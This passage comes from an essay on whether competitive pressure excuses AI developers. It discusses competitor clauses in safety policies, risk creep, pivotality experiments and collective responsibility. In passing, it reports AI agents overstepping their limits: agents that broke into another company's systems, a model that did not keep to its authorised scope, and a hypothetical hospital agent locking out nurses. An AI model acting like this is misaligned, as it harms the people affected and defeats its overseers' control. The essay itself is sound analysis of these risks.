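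Braham and van Hees say that whether an alternative is eligible depends on the circumstances, but they don't offer a general theory. Telling a lie, for instance, may be eligible when other people's actions would otherwise lead to a serious wrong. It seems natural to extend this to costs, so that a developer should accept a larger loss when the harm it might cause is greater. Losing eight weeks of sales would be a lot to ask of B if the only danger were a misprinted invoice, but it isn't when the agent can lock nurses out of their accounts.

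They also apply the condition to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder profits from grazing more animals whatever the others do, and together they ruin the pasture. Each herder who contributed is responsible as long as *some* restraint was eligible. A herder whose family would starve without any cows on the pasture need not keep them all at home, but perhaps he could have kept a few there. A developer likewise usually has options other than racing or closing down. B could have tested for eight weeks, or sold the agent without the power to lock accounts. It could at least have spent an afternoon telling the hospital which tests it had cancelled.

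A developer might reply that it doesn't control the race and so can't be responsible for the result. Van de Poel and Sand discuss an example from Gunnar Björnsson in which three people, unaware of one another, each pour a chemical into a lake. Two portions are enough to poison it, so none of the three could have saved the lake alone. On Fischer and Ravizza's criterion, none of them controlled the outcome, which suggests that none is responsible. Van de Poel and Sand think that conclusion is wrong. They propose a weaker requirement, that the person's act would have made a difference in at least one scenario, though they admit it may be too weak. If a requirement like theirs is right, a developer's lack of control over the race is no excuse by itself.

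### When slowing down is reasonable

The best argument for treating competitive pressure as an excuse appeals to safety rather than profit. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. If that is true, slowing down might increase the danger, and it would be odd to blame a company for not slowing down.

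This is the same kind of justification as staying in a post to keep a worse person out, and it needs the same kind of evidence. The developer has to show that a rival is close behind and less careful, and that the delay is long enough for the rival to overtake it. A three-week delay doesn't give the lead to a company six months behind. In the July 2026 policy, Anthropic says that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", though it thinks the situation is likely enough to prepare for. So by its own account, Anthropic could not yet have used this argument to excuse anything it had done.

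Loss of profit is a weaker excuse. Airlines and drug companies lose money whenever they delay a product for safety reasons, and people expect them to bear the loss. A's launch threatened B's sales, not anybody's life. Häggström suggests four reasons why the leading companies keep going despite the risk:

- They think that somebody else would build the technology anyway.
- They believe it is better for humanity if they get there before their rivals.
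- They have a culture of confidence that they will solve the safety problems in time.
- They respond to short-term commercial incentives.

He insists that explaining behaviour is not the same as excusing it. In his view, a company that acts on the first and last of these reasons is like a player who always defects in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

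The belief about rivals is the one closest to Anthropic's argument about safety. Häggström recounts that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that Anthropic and xAI then grew out of distrust of OpenAI. One of these companies may be more careful than the rest, but they can't all be, so at least some of them are relying on a justification that is false in their case.

Cases between lost profit and a dangerous rival are harder to judge. Suppose B would have gone bankrupt if it had finished the tests. Its employees would have lost their jobs, which is a serious harm but much less serious than several deaths. People can meet the volitional criterion to different degrees, so it is sensible to conclude that this pressure reduces the managers' blame without removing it. They deserve less blame than managers who cut the same tests to win a bonus. A junior engineer who would have been fired for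 objecting deserves even less, or none if someone else would have signed the form anyway.

### The pauses of 2026

Two AI developers slowed down to some extent in the summer and autumn of 2026, though developers have often said that one company cannot slow down alone. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training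 environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, after another incident. The Associated Press reported that the company had paused the training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

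These decisions make it hard for a company of this size to claim that competition left it no room for restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back particular kinds of work, which shows that there were options short of stopping altogether. On Braham and van Hees's account, one eligible form of restraint defeats the excuse if it would have made the company less likely to cause the harm.

The evidence has limits, though. The August pauses lasted weeks, but B gave up eight weeks of testing, so the pauses don't prove that B could have withstood a delay that long. Both companies acted after serious incidents, when carrying on would also have harmed them. They slowed down at about the same time, so neither had to watch its closest rival train at full speed throughout. And OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it ended the hold on its largest run. The shelved release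 is probably the best evidence of the four, because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell. Nobody yet knows whether a leading developer could hold back for a year while the others went on.

### Competitor clauses

Managers usually cite competitive pressure as an excuse after something has gone wrong, but several developers have written it into their safety policies in advance. These passages, called competitor clauses, let a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025, and at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

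Anthropic's clause has changed the most. Its first policy, in 2023, mentioned loosening restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, the policy said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little risk itself. Yet its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable.

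Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped that approach. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies the company's main justification as a collective action problem, which is the argument above about pausing alone. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

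The table compares the clause in version 3.4 with those of three other developers. The wording for the others comes from the policies that Williams and colleagues collected in October 2025. OpenAI's may change, since Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was going to rewrite its safety rules.

| Developer and date of policy | What depends on rivals | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
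| Anthropic, July 2026 | It promises to delay its most capable models until it can make a strong case for safety if it has a clear lead. If all relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it promises to delay until it at least matches them. | It needs clear or strong evidence that one of these situations exists. It plans to keep its current protections in any case. |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. | It must rigorously confirm this, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. |
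| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust its security levels if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. | It considers its recommended security levels effective only if the whole field applies them. |
| Meta, February 2025 | It treats a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. | Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies this in practice. |

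OpenAI and Anthropic treat uncertainty about their rivals in opposite ways. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival lacks them. Anthropic promises a delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, and it concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information. It also makes no such promise when the race is close and one competitor is careless, which is when the temptation to hurry is greatest. However, Anthropic says that it would strongly consider pausing in situations this promise does not cover. In April 2026 it also made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, so it couldn't argue that its policy forced it to continue.

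Meta's clause is in effect the but-for test, and it has the same defect. If Meta and another developer both used this definition, and each had a model that would let a terrorist make the same weapon, neither model would count as a critical risk, because the attack could occur with the other one. Both developers could release their models without breaking their own policies.

The developers' reasoning has some merit. If a terrorist can already get all the help he needs from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on a second, equally capable model may prevent nothing. OpenAI's conditions also help prevent abuse, because the company must make any change public and share supporting information.

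Williams and colleagues reply that a company would find it very hard to show that it was in this situation. It would have to know how capable the rival's model is, though companies struggle to measure the capabilities of even their own models. It would also have to know the rival's safeguards, which may be confidential. Then it would have to show that lowering its own safeguards added no meaningful risk. For misuse, that would be true only if, among other things, criminals knew about the rival's model, could easily switch to it and gained nothing by using both models together.

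The argument mostly fails for accidents. If an agent sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, each additional hospital that uses a poorly protected agent puts more patients at risk of receiving it. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model roughly doubles the danger. Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths.

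A company that recognises a risk, adopts a safeguard and later weakens it because of a competitor will find it hard to say that the risk was unforeseeable, since its own policy shows that it knew. A competitor clause may therefore support the excuse of pressure while undermining the excuse of ignorance.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves partly open whether a company may set its safeguards by comparison with other companies' models. According to Williams and colleagues, one of whom was a vice-chair in drafting it, the Code appears to allow comparison with openly available models when a company decides how well to protect its own model from theft. They find it less clear whether the same applies to other safeguards. The Code also lets companies do less outside testing of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. But the reference model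 must itself count as safe, and the company must know a good deal about it, so a careless rival's closed model would not normally qualify.

### How small steps add up

Competitor clauses can raise overall risk substantially even if every developer follows its own policy. Suppose developers A, B and C accept annual catastrophe risks of 1.0%, 1.2% and 1.5%. Each one's policy lets it raise its risk to at most 10% above that of its riskiest rival, a difference it considers small. The policy limits only increases, so no developer has to lower its risk. In each round, all three check one another's current risk levels and then raise their own as far as the policy permits.

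| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00% | 1.20% | 1.50% |
| 1 | 1.65% | 1.65% | 1.50% |
| 2 | 1.82% | 1.82% | 1.82% |
| 3 | 2.00% | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 7 | 2.92% | 2.92% | 2.92% |
| 8 | 3.22% | 3.22% | 3.22% |

In the first round, A and B move to 10% above C's level, while C stays put because it is already more than 10% above B. After that, each company responds to increases that its own earlier moves helped cause. The highest level grows by a tenth every round and passes 3% in the eighth, more than double its starting value. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year rises from 3.7% to 9.3%. At every step, each company can truthfully say that it went only slightly further than a rival already had.

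None of the four developers has adopted exactly this rule. OpenAI's rule requires it to stay *more* protective than the rival. If all three companies did that, A and B could raise their risk towards C's, but no company could exceed it. However, they would have to measure one another's risks correctly. If each aims to stay 5% below its riskiest rival but overestimates that rival's risk by 16%, it ends up about 10% above, and the risks climb much as they do in the table. An error of that size would not be surprising, because the companies know little about one another's safeguards.

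Risk can also build up without any change in the standard. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the cumulative chance of extinction would pass 50% at the thirty-fifth release.

Companies can't easily plead ignorance of this pattern either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in 2025 that comparisons of this kind could lead to "risk creep". Williams and colleagues describe a gradual form, in which small increases go unnoticed, and a sudden one, in which one company abandons a safeguard and the others quickly follow.

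A fixed ceiling would stop the risk from climbing. If no company may exceed 1.5% whatever its rivals do, A and B can still rise to that level, but then all three have to stop, and the combined risk never exceeds 4.4%. However, a company can abandon a ceiling it sets for itself, and it may do so because the ceiling gives it no relief when a rival ignores it. This was Anthropic's reason for giving up its earlier commitment.

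## Experiments on people whose choice may not matter

A developer that abandons a limit because its rivals ignore it is acting on the belief that holding back alone would achieve little. Economists have tested how this belief affects behaviour by comparing people who know they are "pivotal", meaning that their choice decides the outcome, with people who probably aren't. Many of the participants were students and the sums were small, so the results are better evidence about people in general than about company boards.

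### One mouse or eight

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly undergraduates, €10 each if they agreed to the killing of mice. Of these, 124 decided alone about one mouse each. Anyone who refused got nothing, and the mouse lived. The other 128 were put in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. The payments were the same, but all eight mice died if even one member agreed. The members chose at the same time and could not talk to one another. Everyone in the experiment knew how the mice would be gassed and had seen a video of the process.

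Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. Every mouse in every group died. If being in a group made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the result alone is suggestive.

The comparison probably understates the effect, because a person who was pivotal in a group could save eight mice instead of one. Falk and colleagues estimate from a statistical model that only 8.9% would have agreed if they had decided alone about all eight. The model assumes that how much people cared about the mice was unrelated to how influential they thought they were, which may not be true.

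People's behaviour changed less than the death of every mouse suggests. If people in groups had refused as often as people deciding alone (54% of the time), all eight members would have refused in only about 0.7% of groups, and nearly all the mice would still have died. The deaths were therefore mainly due to the rule that one person was enough to kill the mice. The same would be true of an industry in which any one developer can cause a catastrophe.

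After choosing, the group members estimated the chance that the other seven had all refused, which is the chance that their own choice mattered. Those who gave low estimates were much more likely to have taken the money. In Falk and colleagues' explanation, a person takes the money unless the mice's lives are worth more to them than the profit divided by the chance that their choice matters. Someone who is certain that their choice matters refuses the €10 if the lives are worth more than €10 to them. If the chance is 25%, they refuse only if the lives are worth more than €40.

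About 18% of the people who were certain their choice made no difference refused the money anyway. Falk and colleagues think they were following a moral principle regardless of the consequences, but allow that some may have made a mistake.

The second experiment replaced the mice with a donation. Participants could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of the 121 who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. Another 120 decided in groups of eight, where the charity received €120 if everybody gave and nothing if anybody kept the €10. In these groups 58.3% kept it, and the charity received nothing from any group. The gap was larger than in the first experiment, and chance was a much less likely explanation.

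The researchers then surprised the participants with a second round. People deciding alone behaved almost exactly as before. In the groups, which had just learned that somebody had destroyed their donation, the share keeping the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points. Given how often people gave in the first round, the chance that seven others would all give was about 0.2%, but most participants had put it much higher. Some participants seem to have given because they overestimated their own influence, and to have overestimated it less after the first round.

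Falk and colleagues tested whether people who wanted the money had talked themselves into thinking that their choice didn't matter. They asked 87 observers with nothing to gain from the choice to estimate the same chance, and the two groups' answers were about the same on average. This is some evidence against wishful thinking in the laboratory, but weaker evidence against it at a company that has spent years explaining to itself and its investors why somebody else would build the product.

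### When people see what others have done

Rival developers usually react to one another's model releases rather than choosing simultaneously and in ignorance of one another. A third version of the charity experiment was closer to this. Its 240 participants were split into groups of eight, and the people in each group chose one after another, knowing their place in the order and what everyone before them had done.

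Overall, 72.1% kept the money. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, only eight of the 153 people who chose later gave up their €10. It is hard to see what the other 145 did wrong. The charity was going to get nothing whatever they did, so refusing the money would have cost them €10 and helped nobody. Parfit's later view supports them, since their choice made no one worse off.

In the first round, 43.3% of the people who chose first kept the money, which is not significantly different from the share among people deciding alone. Falk and colleagues suggest several reasons. Giving first makes it more worthwhile for the next person to give, and the first person may hope to set an example. Also, the first person to keep the money is clearly the one who destroyed the donation, even if someone later would have destroyed it anyway. But the donation survived for only two of the 17 first movers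 who gave. In the second round, 76.7% of first movers kept the money.

This resembles the sudden form of risk creep among developers, except that the first selfish choice in the experiment destroyed the whole donation, so later ones did no further damage. A second developer that drops a safeguard usually adds risk of its own, so it cannot reason, as the eighth person in line could, that its choice may make no difference.

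### Markets in which someone else can take the deal

Falk and Szech reported in 2013 that markets wear down morals. In their experiment, 45.9% of people deciding alone were willing to kill a mouse for €10, compared with 75.9% of people trading in a market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated the main effect but concluded from further treatments that repeated play, not the market, had caused it. People deciding alone had chosen once, while the traders had chosen repeatedly, and the gap disappeared when both groups repeated their choices.

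This criticism does not affect the first-round results with the groups of eight, since everyone had chosen only once, but it does matter for any claim that competition itself corrupts people. A manager who cuts a test plan for the fifth time may be responding to rivals, or may just have got used to cutting them.

In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) repeated both kinds of choice and still found some effect of the market. They counted the people who cancelled a €1.50 donation at least once in return for €1.50 or less. Over four rounds, about 59% of people deciding alone did so, compared with 89% of traders who could each make one trade per round. In the first round the figures were 49% and 62%, and that smaller gap could more easily be due to chance. So the disagreement about ordinary markets isn't settled.

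Their main contribution was to vary whether one trader could replace another. Each market had five buyers and five sellers, who bargained over the price of identical units. A buyer and a seller who agreed on a price shared a profit, and their trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, for measles vaccine. The shared profit fell from €3.80 for the earliest trades to €0.20 for the last, but each trade still cancelled €1.50.

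Ziegler and colleagues ran three types of market in Amsterdam, each with 100 participants. The second and third types offered the same profits and differed only in how much one person could trade.

| Limit on each trader | Units traded, as a share of what purely selfish people would trade | People who tried to make the least profitable trades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit out of 5 | 75.5% | 16% |
| 3 units out of 15 | 78.3% | 32% |
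| None, so one person could trade all 15 | 99% | 83% |

With a limit, a trader who stays out reduces the total, because nobody else can use that trader's share. Without a limit, somebody else can make the trade and collect the profit, which is replacement in the strict sense, like D taking over A's customers. The groups of eight were instead a case of overdetermination, since nobody could take another person's €10.

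A few callous people could in theory have produced the 99% by making all the last trades themselves. To test this, Ziegler and colleagues formed markets only from people with moderate concern for the donations, and told the participants this. These markets still reached 99.8%. In the original markets without limits, 72% of the traders who cared more than average about the donations tried to make the least profitable trades.

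The researchers also changed participants' beliefs directly. Before the thirteenth trade, some participants saw figures from an earlier session in which 8.5 traders on average had been active at that point. Others saw figures from a session in which nobody had been active. Of those whose turn it was to make the first offers, 70% tried to trade in the first group and about 44% in the second. Because the researchers decided who saw which figures, this is good evidence that expecting others to act makes people more likely to act. One weakness is that participants' estimates of how likely they were to be pivotal were unrelated to their estimates of how many others would trade, so the analysis relies mainly on the second, simpler question.

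If the same thing happens among developers, those who believe a rival would build a product anyway could help make that belief true. For example, if developers A and B each sell an agent because they expect the other to, both will see their predictions confirmed.

### Whether a social norm holds the excuse back

Public disapproval might prevent this. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) studied whether people use the argument that somebody else will do it if they don't. They describe their data as consistent with the possibility that a clear social norm limits the effect of this excuse. This wording is safer to rely on than that of the 2017 working paper of the same title, which reported that people did not use the excuse at all where a norm classed the selfish action as immoral, and tended to use it where there was no such norm.

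After the trading, Ziegler and colleagues asked participants how most people in the session would rate cancelling a €1.50 donation for €1. The average answer was no better than "somewhat socially inappropriate" in all three types of market, with no significant difference between them. So the traders without limits recognised the same norm as the others but ignored it almost completely.

The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the experiments differed in how replaceable people were. In Bartling and Özdemir's experiments, another participant could take the selfish action if the first declined. In the unlimited market, every trader on the same side could step in at once for the same profit, and participants watched this happen trade after trade. Comparing the second and third markets supports this explanation, because the norm was about equally strong in both, yet people held back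 noticeably only where doing so reduced the number of cancelled donations.

The norms may also have differed in severity. "Somewhat inappropriate" is mild disapproval, and people might resist the excuse better if the action were plainly forbidden. Separating the two explanations would require testing a mild norm and a severe one in the same unlimited market.

If replaceability explains the results, condemning careless releases more strongly may do little as long as each developer thinks its own restraint is pointless. If the severity of the norm matters more, a clear industry standard could help even if no one can enforce it.

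### Telling people that someone else will do it

Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, changed only what people read, whereas the experiments above changed how much a person's choice really mattered. They surveyed a representative sample of the German population and analysed the answers of 2,369 people. Each person made three choices between a cheaper product and one with lower carbon emissions. One choice was between an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train with the same travel time.

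The purchases were imaginary, but the researchers selected a fifth of the participants at random and gave one of each person's choices real consequences. If the person had chosen the flight, they received the €25 difference in cash. If they had chosen the train, the researchers paid an organisation to cut emissions by 156 kg of carbon dioxide, the difference between the two journeys.

One group read that the flight would take place anyway and that someone else might take the seat. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to choose the flight than people who read no message. A similar message made people 5.4 points more likely to choose an ordinary cotton shirt over an organic one, though that result is less certain. A message about imported apples had no clear effect. A separate group read only neutral facts, such as that tickets were still available, and their choices didn't change significantly.

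The excuse was also false, at least within the experiment. Participants were fully pivotal, since nobody else could take their place and choosing the train did lead to the promised cut in emissions. Even so, a single sentence about replacement changed some people's choices. The effect is small and the results are preliminary, but staff at a frontier developer hear this argument repeatedly, and from people they trust.

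A message suggesting that the seat might stay empty or the product might go to waste worked better. It raised the choice of the flight by 12.1 points, the ordinary shirt by 11.5 and the imported apples by 7.9. This message contradicts the argument that someone else will take the seat, yet both made people more willing to fly. A developer that has already paid to train a model is in a comparable position, because shelving the model seems to waste the money.

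Holzmann (2026), *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence*, is the later version of this work and includes a follow-up in which the effects could persist over time. Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others choose did not reliably remove the effects.

Holzmann also ran an experiment with real replacement. In one version, a single buyer could buy up to two products that caused emissions. In the other, a second buyer could buy whatever the first had left. Total purchases were higher in the second version, but apparently not because the first buyers became greedier. They seemed reluctant to take everything, and the second buyers bought what they had left. This contrasts with the results from Amsterdam, because the first buyers' restraint failed to keep total purchases down even though they don't seem to have changed their behaviour much.

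The participants also voted on a carbon price. Support was about five points lower in the version with replacement, but only if the revenue went into the general state budget. This is the opposite of what one might expect, since a rule that binds everyone is most useful when people can't achieve much alone. Holzmann proposes that some voters thought it unfair to price others out of buying, but the evidence is only suggestive.

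### From participants to companies

Giving up €10 is much easier than giving up a product worth billions, but the harm from a disaster is also much greater than the death of a mouse. Under the rule that Falk and colleagues use, someone with a 2% chance of being pivotal should refuse if the harm matters to them more than fifty times as much as the profit. Few people care that much about a mouse, but many would care that much about a disaster that kills thousands, so executives who reason this way might hold back where the students did not. The experiments can't show whether they would, because no researcher can offer people a real chance of causing a disaster.

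The mouse experiment also differs from AI development in its secrecy. Participants received their money in sealed envelopes, so neither the other participants nor the staff who handed out the envelopes knew what they had earned. They had no reputation to lose and nobody to answer to. A company that releases a dangerous model does so under its own name, which ought to make it more careful, but many of the important decisions are made out of public view. B's managers, for example, could cut the testing without any customer knowing.

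One person's influence on a board or release committee depends on its voting rule. In the mouse experiment, one person's agreement was enough to cause the harm. When a release needs every signature, any signatory can block it, and each has more influence over the harm than a member of those groups had. Majority votes lie in between, and Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2020 voting experiment by Brütt, Schram and Sonnemans that had mixed results. The mouse experiment is therefore a better model of rival companies, any of which can release a dangerous product without the others' consent, than of the people inside one company.

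None of the participants had publicly promised to behave well. A specific promise might restrain a company more than a general norm does, because outsiders can point to the exact words the company broke. But the traders in Amsterdam kept cancelling donations even though they recognised that this was inappropriate, so a published principle may not be enough once a company believes that its rivals make its restraint useless. A competitor clause makes that belief part of the promise.

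These studies explain behaviour but do not show who is blameworthy. The fact that most people in a group took the money makes their choice easier to understand, but doesn't justify it. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped conceal Enron's losses before the company went bankrupt in 2001, seems to have understood this. Falk and colleagues quote him as saying that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

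## Whether rival developers can be responsible together

The heads of rival AI companies can talk to one another, unlike the students in Falk and colleagues' groups of eight, who could not do so before deciding about the mice. That may make the companies' heads responsible together for what their competition produces. Whether they are responsible together also affects whether there can be a responsibility gap, since van de Poel's definition requires a collective that others can reasonably hold responsible. If A, B and C were just three companies whose decisions combined badly, there would be no gap in his sense, even if nobody was to blame for the hospital deaths.

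### Three types of collective

Van de Poel and colleagues' 2015 book recognises three types of collective, as the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains:

- An organised group, such as a company, has a procedure for making decisions in its own name.
- People engaged in joint action have a collective aim, meaning that each has in mind something they can only achieve together. Neighbours carrying a piano upstairs are an example.
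- An occasional collection has no such aim, but one can reasonably expect its members to organise, or at least to act jointly, to prevent a harm or do some good.

The book's case study of an occasional collection is a plan to process manure in the Netherlands, which involved farmers, agricultural organisations, a ministry and the European Community. So the members of an occasional collection can be organisations, and they can have conflicting interests.

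A single company easily counts as an organised group. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group is an agent if it forms views about the world, has goals, and acts on both. It is fit to be held responsible if it also faces a morally significant choice, can understand and get evidence about its options, and controls which one it takes. B meets all these conditions. Suppose B sells an AI agent only if its tests are adequate *and* the hospital can reverse the agent's mistakes. Three managers vote on each point.

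| | Are the tests adequate? | Can the hospital reverse mistakes? | Should B sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If B settles each point by majority and then applies its rule, it sells the agent, although two of its three managers think it shouldn't. List and Pettit use cases like this to show that a group's judgement is not just the sum of its members' judgements. This is one way a gap can arise inside a company, because two of the managers can truthfully say they thought the sale was wrong.

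The industry as a whole does not meet these conditions. No committee votes on behalf of all frontier developers, and nobody controls which models the industry releases. The Frontier Model Forum brings several developers together, but it doesn't run their businesses.

Some philosophers doubt that even companies are agents. Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, holds that any claim about a group's responsibility must reduce entirely to claims about its members. If he is right, van de Poel's gap cannot occur. His main reason is that blaming a group would be pointless if it placed no demands on any member. He also denies that each person is less to blame when more people take part. If ten men beat someone to death, each is fully responsible for the death, since otherwise they could reduce their guilt by recruiting more attackers.

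That seems right about the gang, but it is less clear that A deserves full blame for deaths it neither intended nor planned with anyone. Blaming a company can also be useful, because B could stop voting on the two points separately, which would prevent the next bad sale even if no manager had done anything wrong.

Rival developers don't fit the second type much better. On Ludwig's account, people share an intention when each intends to do their part in a plan they all have. A, B and C had no common plan for the hospital, and each would have preferred that the other two not exist. If they form a collective at all, it must be an occasional collection.

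### Blame for failing to organise

Virginia Held defended the idea behind this third type in a 1970 article, *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* In one of her cases, passengers in an underground carriage watch one person strangle another, though together they could easily stop the attack. Held thinks the passengers are responsible as a collection, because any reasonable person could see what to do. In another case, bystanders want to free a man from a collapsed building but disagree about how, and he dies. They aren't to blame for not using a particular method, since the right one wasn't obvious, but Held thinks they may be to blame for not forming a group that could choose one.

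Frontier developers are more like these bystanders than like the passengers. Reasonable people disagree about how fast AI development should go and which tests matter, so it would be unfair to blame developers for failing to adopt one specific plan. On Held's view, one can still blame them for having no way to decide on a plan.

*What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* questions what blaming the collection adds to blaming its members. Someone who tried to cooperate while the others ignored them is, by definition, not part of the collection that failed to act. Each remaining member is individually responsible for not contributing, and there seems to be nothing else to blame. This is a good objection to Held's claim about collections, but it helps anyone who wants to find responsible individuals, because on this view each member that did nothing is to blame.

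Aas, in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, also suggests a test that starts with the members. If each has the obligations they would have if the group were obligated, the group may well be obligated. This test doesn't require first deciding whether an industry is an agent. For developers, these obligations would include telling rivals which precautions they would accept if the others did too, joining talks, and sharing evidence of common dangers.

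### How well the developers fit the description

Expecting people to organise is more reasonable when there are few of them. Climate change involves billions of people, but ten conversations would let each of the five main American developers talk to every other. Adding DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI brings the number of conversations to 28, which is still manageable.

Rival developers also know they share a problem. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to control the pace of automated AI research, but they did not ask for a pause. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories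 included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, and senior people at Google DeepMind and Meta. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported.

An employee's signature does not commit the company, and the signatories disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. After July, though, a developer could hardly deny knowing that senior people at its rivals were worried too.

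The companies had ways of working together before then. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members of the Frontier Model Forum. xAI and the Chinese developers are not on the list. In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement to share information, but few details of how it works are public. OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models in 2025, though only on models they had already released.

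Nor did they lack a plan to start from. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme that Felstead describes in five steps:

1. Developers have their models tested for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails pauses work on that model and similar ones.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work too.
4. The developers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
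5. Work resumes only once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

This is a lot to ask of competitors, but other forms of cooperation are much less demanding. A, B and C could have prevented the hospital deaths without slowing down the industry. They could have run their agents together on a test network for a few days, which might have revealed that B's agent treated A's changes as an attack. Or they could have agreed that none of their agents would alter medical records without a person's approval. The cooperation needed therefore depends on the harm, and a developer that can't arrange a worldwide slowdown may still be able to arrange a joint test.

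### The calls for joint pacing in 2026

The developers moved closer to joint action in September. On the 12th, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He proposed three steps. The first was to place outside evaluators inside each company, and Anthropic committed itself to this whatever its rivals did. The second was for developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress. The third was to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

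According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four largest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised to match Anthropic's first step. Elon Musk of xAI (also called SpaceXAI) wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

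These leaders now seem to have something like a collective aim, since each says he wants a slower industry and none can bring that about alone. But on Ludwig's account they would also need a shared plan in which each intends to do his part, and three words of agreement don't amount to such a plan. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguishes Anthropic's first step, in which the company gives up money and secrecy and so makes its commitment credible, from the second and third, which demand that the state bind its competitors too.

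In November, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier in general. He also said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. Turning to the law makes sense because a law would bind companies that refuse to cooperate, but it can also be a way of waiting for someone else to organise the group.

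### What antitrust law forbids

Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging". In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts normally apply the per se rule to agreements between competitors to limit output, condemning them without examining their effects. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. Felstead applies this law to four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

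| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. | Low, because there is no agreement. |
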